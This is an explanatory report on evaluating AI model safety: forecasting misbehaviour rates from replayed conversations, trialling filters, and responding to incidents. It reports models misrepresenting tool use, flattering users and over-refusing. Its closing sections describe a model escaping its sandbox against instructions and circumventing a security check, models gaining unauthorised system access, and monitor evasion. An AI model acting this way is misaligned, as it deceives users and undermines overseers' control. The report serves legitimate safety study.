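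Common behaviours affect this score most. The gain from the forecast for lying about tools almost exactly offset the loss from the forecast for fabricated facts, and calculator hacking accounts for most of the remaining deficit. A developer concerned mainly with rare and dangerous content might weight the categories differently, but it would have to choose the weights before seeing the results.

The simulation was more often closer than the assumption of no change in categories where the real rate moved most. It was closer in eight of the 11 categories whose rate moved by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only three of the other nine. Nobody knows before release which categories will fall in which group, so a developer cannot use the simulation for the first group and last year's figures for the second.

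A developer can, however, combine the simulation with the previous model's real rate. The simulation underestimated harassment by almost half in all three releases. For GPT-5.4, it forecast 36.5 per 100,000, but the real rate was 63.4. When the previous model answered the same kind of prefixes, its simulated rate was 37.6, while its real rate was 56.0. The simulation therefore predicted a fall of about 3% between the two models. Applying that fall to the previous model's real rate gives a forecast of about 54, much closer to the result. This correction works when the simulation's bias stays the same from one model to the next, but it would have made the forecast for disallowed sexual content worse.

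OpenAI has since started to compare simulated rates with each other for a similar reason. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) compares rates from a simulation of the flagship model, GPT-5.6 Sol, with rates from a simulation of its predecessor, so that biases common to both cancel out.

### When OpenAI made the forecasts

OpenAI's summary describes the GPT-5.4 forecasts as preregistered, but the paper gives a more complicated history. The researchers filed forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release. They then made the simulation more realistic and filed new forecasts on 20 April, when the model was already in use, one day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. After looking, they found two mistakes in the figures for the alternatives, including a GPT-5.2 rate that someone had copied as 74 instead of 267.7. Correcting the mistakes made the simulation look worse, and they published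 the results at all three stages:

| Forecasts | Closer than "no change" | *p* | Closer than hard prompts | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 March, before release | 11 of 20 | 0.64 | 7 of 9 | 0.13 |
| 20 April, outcomes still unseen | 12 of 20 | 0.20 | 8 of 9 | 0.006 |
| Corrected, outcomes known | 11 of 20 | 0.66 | 6 of 9 | 0.047 |

Only the forecasts of 6 March were ready before the release, and they did not beat either alternative at the usual 5% significance level. The paper warns against treating the final result against hard prompts as confirmation, even though its *p* is just under 0.05.

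The hard prompts were also at a disadvantage in this comparison, because the researchers converted scores on them into rates by fitting a line for each category through the results of only three earlier models. GPT-5.4 failed none of the hard prompts about non-violent wrongdoing, so the line gave a rate of 0.7 per 100,000. The real rate was 11.4, and the simulation had forecast 12.0. A developer with results from more models could probably fit a better line.

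### Calculator hacking

In calculator hacking, which first appeared in GPT-5.1, the model uses its web browser tool to do arithmetic but behaves as though it had carried out a search. Suppose a pharmacy customer asks how much of an ingredient three tablets contain. The assistant types the multiplication into the browser, gets the right number, and presents it as something it looked up. The customer may then believe the assistant checked the dose against a medical source.

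Calculator hacking, in which GPT-5.1 used a browser as a calculator, was the only significant new kind of misalignment that Williams and colleagues knew of in ChatGPT traffic during the period. Their automated audit found it in a simulated deployment of GPT-5.1, so they conclude that an audit before the release would have found it too. This is encouraging, because no ordinary test had been looking for it. But it is a single case, and OpenAI already knew about the behaviour. It also had the highest rate of any misaligned behaviour in the three releases, and a rarer failure would have given the audit far fewer examples to find.

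For GPT-5.4, the researchers predicted that no new misaligned behaviour would occur in more than about 3 of every 100,000 replies. A behaviour at that rate would appear about 20 times in their sample of 700,000, with about a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. Their audit of real conversations found nothing new. The conclusion depends on their assumption that the audit never misses a behaviour that appears at least ten times, which they have tested on only one real case, calculator hacking.

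The same behaviour then produced the largest error in the GPT-5.4 forecasts. If the simulation used all of the roughly 200,000 GPT-5.2 conversations, its rate of 1.7 per 100,000 amounts to about three cases, while the real rate of 35.2 per 100,000 would have produced about 70. Chance cannot explain a difference that large, so the simulated model must have been answering under different conditions from the real one.

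### Where the errors came from

A forecast can go wrong because the test environment differs from the real one, for example in how the browser tool works, or because people send the new model different requests from those they sent the old one. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 on prefixes from its own conversations, once it had some. This gives a third rate, *r*(5.4 → 5.4), measured on the right requests but still in the simulated environment.

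Comparing that rate with GPT-5.4's real rate isolates the error from the environment. Comparing it with the original forecast, *r*(5.4 → 5.2), isolates the effect of the changed requests, because the model and the environment are the same in both. The two errors multiply:

*r*(5.4 → 5.2) / *r*(5.4) = [*r*(5.4 → 5.2) / *r*(5.4 → 5.4)] × [*r*(5.4 → 5.4) / *r*(5.4)].

Suppose a behaviour actually occurs 20 times per 100,000 replies. The simulated environment suppresses it, so the model's own prefixes give a rate of only 5. The older prefixes contain twice as many risky requests, so they give a rate of 10. The forecast is then too low by a factor of 2, although the environment alone would make it too low by a factor of 4. Because the extra risky requests partly offset the environment's error, a developer that looked only at the forecast would underestimate how unfaithful its simulation was.

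The environment caused most of the largest errors in OpenAI's results. With a perfect environment, no forecast would have been off by more than a factor of about 2.5. The forecast for calculator hacking was too low by a factor of 21, so the environment must account for a factor of at least eight. The researchers suspect the main cause was that they generated replies with different software from that used for real traffic, and they say they have since fixed this.

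Forecast errors caused by the developer's own software are easier to fix than errors caused by changes in what people ask, which a developer cannot know in advance. A developer can also test for environment errors before release by having the old model answer prefixes from its own past traffic and comparing the resulting failure rate with its real one. OpenAI ran this test on GPT-5.5 in July 2026. The median error was a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour. Most of the errors for disallowed content were small enough to be due to chance, but several of those for misaligned behaviour were not.

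The mix of requests changes even while the model stays the same. In the median category, failure rates varied more from week to week within one deployment than from one model to the next. Changes to the system prompt during the deployment may explain some of that variation. Williams and colleagues sampled prefixes from a long period and now think the most recent conversations might have been better. A pharmacy would also have to consider the season. Conversations from February would contain many questions about cold remedies and few about hay fever, so they would be a poor basis for forecasting behaviour after a release in May.

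The July report also shows that a change in measurement can look like a change in behaviour. In April OpenAI estimated that GPT-5.5 would violate its harassment policy in about 56 of every 100,000 replies. In July the estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 8.6, yet the simulation found no significant difference in harassment between the two models. Most of the apparent sixfold improvement must therefore come from changes in how OpenAI measured harassment. OpenAI said such changes also prevented it from fairly checking its April forecasts against GPT-5.5's real behaviour, so the fifth step, testing the forecast, did not happen for that release. It promised to make this check possible in future.

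### Simulated tools for coding agents

Replaying a conversation is much harder when the model can use tools. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls in one task, reading files, running programs and contacting other systems. By the time the developer replays the task, the files have changed. Giving an unreleased model access to live systems could also cause the damage the developer is trying to forecast.

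OpenAI's answer was to have a second model play the part of the tools. When the agent asks for a file or sends a command, the second model writes the response that the real tool would probably have given. Williams and colleagues tried this on about 120,000 tasks from OpenAI employees' use of Codex, with GPT-5.5 as the agent and GPT-5.4 as the simulated tools. They gave the tool simulator four kinds of help:

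- the record of the original task, so that an identical request gets an identical response;
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which it can actually run commands that need no outside access;
- a searchable collection of past tool calls and their responses;
- access to network services that lets it read information but not change anything.

The original record also includes ordinary failures, such as a service that did not respond. Unexpected tool failures often lead agents to misbehave, so a simulator that always returned a valid response would remove this cause of misbehaviour.

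To test the realism, the researchers showed another copy of GPT-5.4 the start of a task and two continuations, one real and one simulated, and asked it to pick the real one. Without the extra help, this judge picked the simulated run 11.6% of the time. With all four kinds of help, it did so 49.5% of the time; random guessing would give 50%. The researchers had used agents to improve the simulator's and the judge's instructions alternately over eight rounds.

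A judge that cannot tell two runs apart may simply be weak. In July OpenAI used the newer GPT-5.6 Sol to judge simulated runs of the same model, and it mistook the simulated run for the real one only 42% of the time. Both the judge and the agent had changed, so this could mean either that the newer model is better at spotting simulations or that its runs are harder to simulate.

Realistic runs could also have the wrong failure rate, because the judge might miss a small difference that matters a great deal for safety. A more direct check is to simulate a model whose behaviour is already known. OpenAI reports that when GPT-5.4 replayed its own Codex tasks, its rates of misaligned behaviour were just about within the margin of error of the real rates.

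The tool simulator has the least information when the new model does something the old one never did, which is also when the developer most needs to know what would happen. If the new pharmacy assistant tries to cancel an order and no earlier version ever cancelled one, the simulator has no past response to copy and has to make up what the ordering system would do.

OpenAI has used these simulations to forecast serious misbehaviour by its models during internal use. It assigns severity 3 to misaligned actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting data from cloud storage without approval. In April the simulation put the rate of these actions at 0.01% for both GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. In July it predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would take them more often than GPT-5.5, and monitoring of internal use showed an increase of similar size. This is good evidence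 that the simulation can detect such a change, but it is not a full test of forecasting, because some of the replayed tasks came from employees' use of an early version of GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Real transcripts as starting points for new scenarios

Anthropic also uses real internal transcripts as seeds for test scenarios. A seed gives the test a realistic task and setting, but the scenario can then develop differently from the original, whereas replaying a transcript keeps the original requests unchanged.

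Suppose the pharmacy has a transcript of an employee asking the assistant to tidy up a list of repeat prescriptions. A replay would give the new model the same list and request, and in most cases nothing would go wrong. A scenario built from the transcript could keep the list but add an expired prescription and a manager who wants the job finished within five minutes. The developer would learn whether the assistant renews an expired prescription under pressure, a failure that might occur only once in a million ordinary tasks.

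Like other stress tests, this one does not measure how often the model fails in use, so a developer checking a limit on the frequency of failures would still have to replay an unaltered sample of transcripts. The additions might also make the scenario look artificial, which is the problem real transcripts were supposed to solve.

### What past traffic cannot show

OpenAI does not expect its simulation to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. At that rate, a sample of 200,000 messages would contain no example 37% of the time. A catastrophic failure that happens once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million conversations. Williams and colleagues suggest stratified sampling for such cases, but this helps only if the developer knows which conversations are risky.

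Attacks are also hard to simulate from past traffic, because attackers adapt to the model they face. Suppose someone spent three messages persuading the old pharmacy assistant to order sleeping tablets without a prescription. In the replay, the new assistant refuses the fourth message and the simulation records a safe reply, but a real attacker would then try something else. The new model may also have weaknesses that no attacker has exploited yet, since none has had access to it. OpenAI therefore says that the simulation cannot replace red-teaming or other adversarial tests.

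New abilities change what people ask for. When the pharmacy first connects its assistant to the ordering system, none of the old conversations will contain a request for a refill, because customers knew the assistant could not order one. Replaying even a million of those conversations would reveal nothing about wrong orders. The GPT-5 models in the study were fairly similar to one another, and Williams and colleagues warn that their results do not show how well the method would work after a sudden jump in a model's abilities. A developer adding a new ability could start with a small release and use its first conversations as new prefixes.

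Many of the labels depend on reasoning that a grader can read. A grader labels a claim as fabricated only if the model's reasoning, which the user doesn't see, indicates that the model knew the claim was untrue. If a model stops writing down such reasoning, its measured rate of fabrication falls even though its behaviour is the same.

Differences in how much misbehaviour a monitor catches may already affect comparisons of recent models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a simulation with more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks, in which Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. It also reports that Astra is less likely to include incriminating information in its reasoning and can sometimes evade OpenAI's monitors when researchers instruct it to. If a monitor caught 90% of one model's serious misbehaviour and only 45% of the next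 model's, the number of flags would halve even if both models misbehaved equally often. So large a drop in detection seems unlikely, because the evasion occurred mostly when researchers asked for it, and Astra also did better in OpenAI's other tests of whether it respects security restrictions. But some of the fall in flags could still come from less revealing reasoning. To find out how much, OpenAI would need to measure what share of known misbehaviour its monitor catches in each model.

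## How is a new safeguard tried on live use before it becomes policy?

A developer can learn from a forecast that its model needs a safeguard, but not whether a particular safeguard will help. Developers have good reason to try a new filter on part of their live traffic first, as web companies do with new pages, because a filter that does well in a test can be unusable in the product.

The pharmacy's developer proposes a filter that compares answers about doses with the customer's recent purchases. If two products share an ingredient, the filter holds back the answer and refers the customer to a pharmacist. The developer tests it on 500 dangerous requests, from people about to take the same ingredient twice, and 500 ordinary ones. The filter handles 97% of the 1,000 requests correctly. It catches 475 of the dangerous ones and wrongly holds back five of the ordinary ones, for example one from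 someone who bought the other product for a relative.

In real use, only one request in 10,000 is dangerous. Out of a million requests a month, the filter catches 95 of the 100 dangerous ones and holds back about 10,000 ordinary ones, so more than a hundred customers go without an answer for each one it protects. Someone who asks 20 questions a year has an 18% chance of at least one needless referral. If the pharmacy would accept ten wrong referrals for each right one, the filter could hold back at most about 95 ordinary requests per 100,000, roughly a tenth of its present rate. A test with 500 ordinary requests could not show that the rate is that low, even if the filter held back none of them.

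*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype filter that Anthropic built to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its developers had put robustness first, and it refused about 44% of traffic from Claude.ai, the company's chat website.

### Shadow runs

In a shadow run, the developer applies the safeguard to live traffic and records its decisions without acting on them. Customers get their answers as usual, and the developer learns how often the safeguard would have intervened.

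*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports a shadow run of Anthropic's next generation of filters on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. A small detector that reads the model's internal activity screened every exchange and passed about 5.5% to a separate classifier trained to recognise harmful exchanges. The system would have refused 0.05% of queries.

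Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary for general readers, presents 50 per 100,000 as the refusal rate on harmless queries during a month of deployment. The paper defines this figure as the share of all queries refused. Some of the refused queries may have been harmful, so the figure is an upper limit on the harmless queries that the system would have refused.

The main weakness of a shadow run is that it records the filter's decisions without enforcing them, so it can't show how people would react. If the filter actually blocked a customer's question, the customer might rephrase it, phone the shop or give up. The run also leaves the blocking mechanism untested. During the trial of the 2025 prototype, an implementation error let people receive up to 128 more tokens (word fragments) after the filter had flagged an answer. A record of the filter's decisions alone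 would not have revealed the error. Someone also has to read a sample of the flagged requests to find out which decisions were right.

Some safeguards only ever record what they detect. Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity* describes a system in which Claude assesses the safety of a conversation straight after answering. The system has run on a large part of Claude's traffic since June 2026, and it flags conversations for later review without blocking any. On Claude Fable 5, it finds 78% of the potentially harmful conversations that a more expensive classifier flags, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. The 78% and 94% figures leave out harmful conversations that both systems miss. The same false-positive rate made the pharmacy's filter unusable, but it may be tolerable here because the system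 doesn't block anyone.

### Randomised comparisons

To learn how a filter affects customers, the developer can switch it on for a random half of them. Both groups use the same model at the same time, so a model update during the trial affects both and is not mistaken for an effect of the filter. The developer should assign customers, rather than single requests, to the groups. Otherwise, a customer whose question was blocked by the filter could ask again and get an unfiltered answer.

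Companies that run many online experiments also check that the assignment to groups works. They may first give both groups the same version, which should produce no difference, and they compare the group sizes. If the pharmacy assigned customers evenly at random but has records for 48,000 with the filter and 50,000 without, chance is very unlikely to explain the gap. The filter may be crashing the app for some customers and causing their records to go missing, which could make a comparison of the remaining customers badly wrong.

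The greatest limitation is that serious harm is often too rare to count. Suppose one conversation in a million ends with a customer in hospital, and the filter would halve that rate. To detect the change, the developer would need about 47 million conversations in each group, by the same formula that gave 470,000 answers per version for detecting a fall in dangerous answers. Developers therefore count something more common, such as dangerous answers, and assume that fewer of these mean fewer injuries. That assumption would be wrong if customers who got a referral instead of an answer took the tablets without asking anyone else.

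A large experiment can also measure the wrong thing. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update of 25 April 2025 that made GPT-4o flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing it three days later. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a news article, some testers had found the model slightly "off", but positive user ratings in A/B tests persuaded OpenAI to launch it. Users may well prefer a model that flatters them, so a larger experiment with the same measure would only have made the company more confident in the wrong decision.

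### Staged rollouts

In a staged rollout, the developer gives the safeguard to perhaps 1% of customers, then 10%, then everyone, and checks the results before each step. This limits the damage from faults that appear quickly, such as a filter that slows down the app. In the pharmacy's case, 1% of a month's traffic is 10,000 requests, with about 100 needless referrals and one dangerous request. The first stage would therefore give a fair estimate of how often the filter causes needless referrals, but almost no information about how well it protects against dangerous requests.

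Early results can be misleading because the first customers may be unusual, especially if they are employees or volunteers. Customers also adapt. After several needless referrals, some might stop logging in, so the filter would no longer have access to their purchases, and others might switch to another chatbot. False alarms would then fall even though the filter had not improved.

IBTimes UK's *OpenAI and Anthropic AI Tools Restrict Users Trying to Remove Surveillance Ads* reports that Matt Brown, a computer security consultant, suggested overly cautious safeguards were encouraging him to invest in his own hardware and alternative models. If people like him leave, the refusal rate among the remaining users will look better. The developer should therefore also count how many customers stop using the product, and run each stage long enough for habits to change.

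Health researchers sometimes combine staging with randomisation in a stepped-wedge trial. Every hospital gets the new procedure, but in random order, and the hospitals still waiting serve as the comparison group. A pharmacy chain could introduce its filter region by region in the same way. If the developer updated the model halfway through, the update would reach regions with and without the filter at the same time.

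### Before-and-after comparisons

The simplest design is to introduce the safeguard for everyone and compare results before and after. Its main weakness is that other things may change at the same time. Suppose dangerous answers at the pharmacy fall from 10 to 4 per 100,000 after the developer introduces the filter together with a new model. If the new model alone would have cut the rate to 5, the filter is responsible for only one of the six answers avoided.

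OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports a comparison of this kind. The company worked with more than 170 clinicians to improve how ChatGPT responds to people in distress. It then estimated how much less often the model's responses fell short of the company's written guidelines in real traffic, and gave results from two other measurements as well. An automated test used more than 1,000 difficult conversations per topic, and clinicians compared the new model with the older GPT-4o on 507 to 677 responses per topic. The table shows the reduction in undesired responses, with the automated scores converted from success rates into failure rates:

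| Topic | Real traffic, estimate | Automated test on hard cases | Clinicians, compared with GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis and mania | 65% | 89% (from 73% to 8%) | 39% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 65% | 61% (from 23% to 9%) | 52% |
| Emotional reliance on the model | about 80% | 94% (from 50% to 3%) | 42% |

All the results point in the same direction, which is good evidence that responses improved. But the automated test showed a clearly larger improvement than real traffic did for two of the three topics. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* explains that, for those two, the company had picked conversations that its existing models handled badly. It later did the same for GPT-5.5. This selection may explain part of the difference, because even an unchanged model that fails at random half the time will do better on a second attempt at the questions it failed. The clinicians' figures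 may be lower partly because they use a different starting point from the real-traffic estimates, which compare the new model with the 15 August 2025 version of GPT-5.

The estimates for real traffic also have problems. Only about 0.01% of messages showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, so a random sample of 100,000 messages would contain about ten, and OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can change the figures substantially. The clinicians agreed on whether a response was desirable in only 71 to 77% of cases. OpenAI reports the reductions as percentages without the initial failure rates, so readers cannot work out how many bad responses remained.

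It is also hard to say which change helped. Besides retraining the model, OpenAI expanded access to crisis hotlines, added reminders to take breaks, and sent sensitive conversations that began with other models to safer ones. In late September, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said the company had started testing a system to switch models in the middle of a sensitive chat (quoted in Willison, 2025). Some distressed users in October may therefore have got a better response because a different model answered them. For self-harm, OpenAI attributes the 65% reduction to both the additional safeguards and the improved model.

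OpenAI could have separated the effects by introducing the changes weeks apart and measuring the failure rate weekly. It could also have had the August and October models answer the same past conversations, to isolate the new model's effect from the switching system's.

### What a safeguard costs

Whatever the design, the developer has to measure what the safeguard costs as well as the harm it prevents. Cunningham and colleagues give the running cost and the share of real queries refused for four versions of Anthropic's filters:

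| System | Computing cost (earlier system = 100) | Queries refused per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier system, with separate filters for requests and answers | 100 | 73 |
| One classifier that reads each answer together with the request | 150 | 38 |
| A cheap classifier first, then a better one for exchanges it flags | 27.8 | 36 |
| A detector inside the model first, then a classifier for exchanges it flags | 3.5 | 50 |

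The last system, which the company tried in the shadow run, would refuse 14 more queries per 100,000 than the one before it, while using about an eighth of the compute. According to Anthropic's summary, it adds about 1% to the compute needed to run the model, compared with 23.7% for the 2025 system.

The summary also claims an 87% drop in refusals, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but these two figures come from different measurements. The 0.38% is an increase in refusals across 5,000 sampled conversations, or only about 19 extra refusals. Sharma and colleagues measured it on an older model, with rules that covered only chemical weapons, and counted conversations instead of queries. In Cunningham and colleagues' own comparison, the rate fell from 0.073% to 0.050%, a drop of about a third.

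The scope of a filter's rules can affect its false-positive rate as much as the technology does. When Sharma and colleagues used their improved method with the broader rules on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the false-positive rate on real traffic was about 1.74%. A developer that widens a filter's rules therefore needs to measure the rate again, even if the software stays the same.

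An average refusal rate can also hide which users are affected most. Sharma and colleagues found a more noticeable increase in wrong refusals for questions about chemistry. If all 50 refusals per 100,000 queries went to a profession that sends 0.5% of the queries, its members would have one query in ten refused. According to IBTimes UK, one user said that OpenAI had banned his account after he used Codex to examine Samsung televisions. Tarun Gogineni, an engineer at the company, said that people should not be banned merely for taking devices apart in this way, and called the blocks largely accidental.

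Average delay can be misleading for the same reason. Suppose a second check takes one second and applies to 5.5% of requests, the share in Anthropic's shadow run. The check adds about a twentieth of a second on average, but one request in 18 takes a second longer. The developer should report the longest delays along with the average.

Whether a safeguard is practical can depend on how much staff time it takes. If the pharmacy's first filter sends 10,000 needless referrals a month to pharmacists, and each takes three minutes, the pharmacy needs 500 extra hours a month, or about three full-time pharmacists. A filter with a tenth of the false alarms would add about 50 hours.

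### Choosing between false alarms and missed harm

A stricter filter usually catches more harm and produces more false alarms, so the developer has to decide how to weigh the two. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) show how much this choice matters in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. At Google DeepMind, they trained small detectors that use a model's internal activity to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks. To imitate real use, they trained the detectors on traffic from one Google product and tested them on traffic from another.

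They combined the errors into one score, in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic weighed ten times as much as a missed attack. An earlier version of the score had made it 50 times as much. The table shows results for the design they selected:

| Error | False alarm weighs 50 times as much | False alarm weighs 10 times as much |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short prompts flagged | 0.21% | 0.7% |
| Ordinary very long prompts flagged | 0.37% | 1.23% |
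| Short harmless questions about security flagged | 2.01% | 6.71% |
| Short harmful prompts missed | 16.71% | 8.58% |

The new weights halved the missed attacks and more than tripled the false alarms. If 10 in 100,000 short prompts were harmful, the detector would catch about one more harmful prompt and flag about 490 more harmless ones. That may be worthwhile if a flag leads only to a second automatic check, but probably not if it blocks the user. Kramár and colleagues changed the weights because too many attacks got through, and they published both sets of results. A developer that changes the weights after seeing the results needs to run a new test.

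The results also show that a detector can fail under conditions missing from its training. One design, trained only on shorter prompts, flagged 1.12% of ordinary short prompts but 82.14% of ordinary prompts with hundreds of thousands of words of computer code added.

Work by Kramár and colleagues informed the detectors that Google now uses in Gemini. The error rates come from fixed datasets, so a shadow run would still be needed to find out how often the detectors flag live requests. Kramár and colleagues also tested having a cheap detector pass uncertain cases to a full language model. This combination made fewer errors than the language model alone at roughly a fiftieth of the cost, although the margins of error were wide.

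### Is it fair to withhold a safeguard?

In a randomised comparison, half the pharmacy's customers go without the filter. A developer that expects the filter to prevent double doses knowingly leaves those customers at risk, usually without asking them. A shadow run can be even harder to defend, because the system may record that a customer is about to take too much and then do nothing.

Medical researchers face the same objection, and they usually answer that a randomised trial is acceptable as long as experts are uncertain which treatment is better. The same reasoning applies to many filters. The first version of the pharmacy's filter would have turned away 10,000 ordinary customers a month, some of whom needed an answer quickly, so nobody could be sure whether customers would be better off with it or without it. Introducing an untested filter for everyone would also have exposed more people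 to its mistakes than a trial would.

A company with strong evidence that a safeguard works can be at fault for delaying it, even if the comparison group keeps its existing protection. The argument that this group loses nothing is therefore less convincing.

The developer can design the trial to reduce the risk. It can set a rule in advance for stopping early, and during a shadow run it can have a pharmacist contact customers in the most serious cases. It can also give the filter to 90% of customers instead of half, although it would need about 2.8 times as many customers for the same precision.

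These replies do not justify leaving a random group without a filter against help with biological weapons, because a single failure could harm people far outside the trial. The developer would also learn almost nothing about how much harm the filter prevents from a randomised comparison, because such attacks are too rare to count. The developer can instead keep the existing filter on for everyone and run the new one in shadow, recording its decisions without acting on them. This measures how often the new filter would refuse and how much it costs to run, but not how it would judge answers that the old filter stopped the model from finishing.

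### Using real conversations

All these designs use real conversations. In a pharmacy's conversations, customers disclose illnesses, pregnancies and addictions to get advice, and many would not expect a tester to read what they wrote.

One precaution is to remove personal details from the traffic, as Kramár and colleagues did. This helps, but an unusual combination of medicines in a small town might still identify someone. Removing details can also spoil the test, because the pharmacy's filter needs the customer's purchases to work. Another option is to use only conversations from customers who allow it, but those customers may differ from the rest. OpenAI's deployment simulations have the same problem.

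A shadow run can avoid some of these problems because the filter reads the conversation inside the live system, and the developer can store only the filter's decision. People still have to read some flagged conversations to judge whether the filter was right. According to Business Today, Anthropic says its self-assessment system collects no additional data, but that the company may keep flagged conversations for investigation.

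Because harm is rare, most flagged conversations belong to people who did nothing wrong. A developer could reasonably have reviewers read a random sample of the flags, limit who may see them, and delete each conversation once a reviewer judges it harmless. Serious cases may need longer storage, and customers should be able to find out in advance how long that storage lasts.

### The adoption record

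A developer that decides to adopt a safeguard should write down the basis for the decision, so that someone else can later check whether it still holds. Suppose the pharmacy's developer makes its filter less sensitive and tries it again in a shadow run of 200,000 requests. The record might look like this:

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Limits set before the trial | At most 100 ordinary requests held back per 100,000; at least 75% of dangerous requests caught; at most 50 hours of pharmacists' time a month |
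| Result | 160 ordinary requests held back, or 80 per 100,000 (95% interval 68 to 93); 85 of 100 known dangerous requests caught (76% to 91%); about 40 hours a month |
| Still unknown | Whether injuries fall; how customers react to a referral |
| Owner | A named manager who can change the filter or switch it off |
| New test | After a change of model, system prompt, ordering tool or country; if referrals double within a week; after any injury; at the latest after six months |

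Sharma and colleagues also set limits on false positives before adjusting their improved filters, such as a maximum increase of 0.5 percentage points on longer conversations from the public WildChat collection. They looked for the settings that caught the most harmful requests within those limits. They then measured the effect on Anthropic's own traffic, where refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points.

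The owner has to make sure that the filter works and keeps running. The Next Web reported a gap in Anthropic's biological filters that lasted eleven months. Regularly comparing the amount of traffic passing through the filters with total traffic might have exposed the gap much sooner.

Companies already publish some records of changes to their safety policies and safeguards. The page for Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023), its main safety policy, lists each version with its date and a short account of the changes. For example, the entry for 26 May 2026 explains a revision to the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic's risk report also has a section on changes to its safeguards since the previous report. A record of an individual safeguard would need more detail, including the trial's results and the limits it had to meet.

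How a safeguard works can determine when it needs a new test. The detector in Anthropic's shadow run reads the internal activity of Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the company cannot assume that the measured refusal rate will hold for a detector in another model. An incident that the adopted safeguard should have prevented is also a strong reason to repeat the trial before the scheduled date.

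## What happens when internal use contradicts the evaluations?

In spring 2026, OpenAI gave its staff limited access to an unreleased model that could work alone on hard problems for very long periods. The model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known claim in geometry. While being monitored, it did things that the company's existing evaluations had not revealed.

In one case the model was attempting a public benchmark for training a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI told it to post the results only on Slack, but the benchmark's instructions were to submit them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model followed the benchmark's instructions, spending an hour finding a way out of its sandbox, an isolated computing environment, and then publishing the results. Earlier models had given up at that point. In another case the model tried to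 obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem. When a security check blocked it, the model got around the check and told the user it had done so.

Persistence can turn a small weakness into a likely failure. If each attempt to leave a sandbox has a 1% chance of success, a model that tries 100 times has a 63% chance of getting out. A test that ends after the first attempt would make this model look as safe as one that tries only once. Similarly, controls that check each action separately can miss a series of individually acceptable actions that add up to something nobody would have approved.

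OpenAI paused access and wrote new evaluations based on the incidents. It had found that its models got worse at remembering instructions as tasks went on, so it trained the model to remember them during long tasks. It also added a monitor that follows a whole session and can pause it until the user has reviewed it, and it made the model's actions easier for users to inspect. OpenAI then replayed a small set of internal tasks on which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. It then restored limited access under continued monitoring.

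### Did better test results go with safer use?

OpenAI says that improving on the new tests led to safer behaviour in use, but it gives no test scores or failure rates. It also changed the training and monitoring together, so the monitor might have reduced incidents even if the training had no effect. To separate the two effects, OpenAI would have to count the model's attempts before and after the training, including those the monitor blocked.

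The replay is weak evidence that the safeguards work because its tasks came from the kind of incident that guided their design. OpenAI also notes that a replay does not always reproduce the original misbehaviour. Suppose the model misbehaves again in 60 of 100 replays and the monitor stops 54 of these attempts. Then 94 replays end well, but 40 of them would have ended well without the monitor.

In the several weeks after access returned, OpenAI observed no serious circumvention of its safeguards, but it does not say how many sessions there were. If such a circumvention had previously occurred in one session in 500, the company would need about 1,500 sessions without one to be 95% confident that the rate had fallen.

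The severity ratings also depend partly on luck. In one of the missed cases, the model issued a command that could have stopped every process it had permission to stop on a shared system, but the command timed out. If the pharmacy assistant ordered double-strength tablets and a network fault blocked the order, the developer should still count this as a serious failure.

thezvi objects that the new safeguards mostly catch the model's attempts and leave its tendency to make them. He doubts that forgotten instructions were the main cause, and he warns that patching one incident after another becomes dangerous as models grow more capable. OpenAI did report that the memory training kept the model aligned for longer, so it changed the model as well as its surroundings. Without a count of attempts, however, outsiders cannot tell how much of the tendency remains.

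### What Anthropic paused and restarted

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July 2026 that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported another case from its own testing. In all four cases, the models were deliberately run without their usual cyber safeguards. In the three that Anthropic disclosed, a mistake in an outside company's test environment had left internet access open.

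According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the work the company paused included reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success. A training environment is one of these tasks, along with its tools and scoring.

| Paused work on unreleased models | Measures before restarting | Status on 31 August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own cyber evaluations | A classifier that blocks attempts to escape, ends the task and alerts a person; stronger isolation for high-risk tests | Running |
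| Cyber evaluations by outside organisations | Adoption of a set of practices for safe testing | Running |
| Higher-risk training environments | A similar classifier, adapted so that training does not reward the model for evading it | Mostly running; some waiting for manual review, others for a better classifier |

The practices for outside testers include blocking internet access by default, checking the sandbox before every evaluation, and phrasing limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of claiming that there is no connection. In the July incidents, the models had been told they had no internet access when they did. Anthropic thinks this may have led them to doubt that the systems they found were real.

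OpenAI also restarted its research piece by piece after an incident of its own that July. Tying each restart to a condition is better than setting a date, because the problem may not be fixed by then. But the published conditions mostly require only that a safeguard be in place. Anthropic does not state what share of escape attempts its classifier must catch, so outsiders can't tell whether a weak classifier would have been enough to restart the work.

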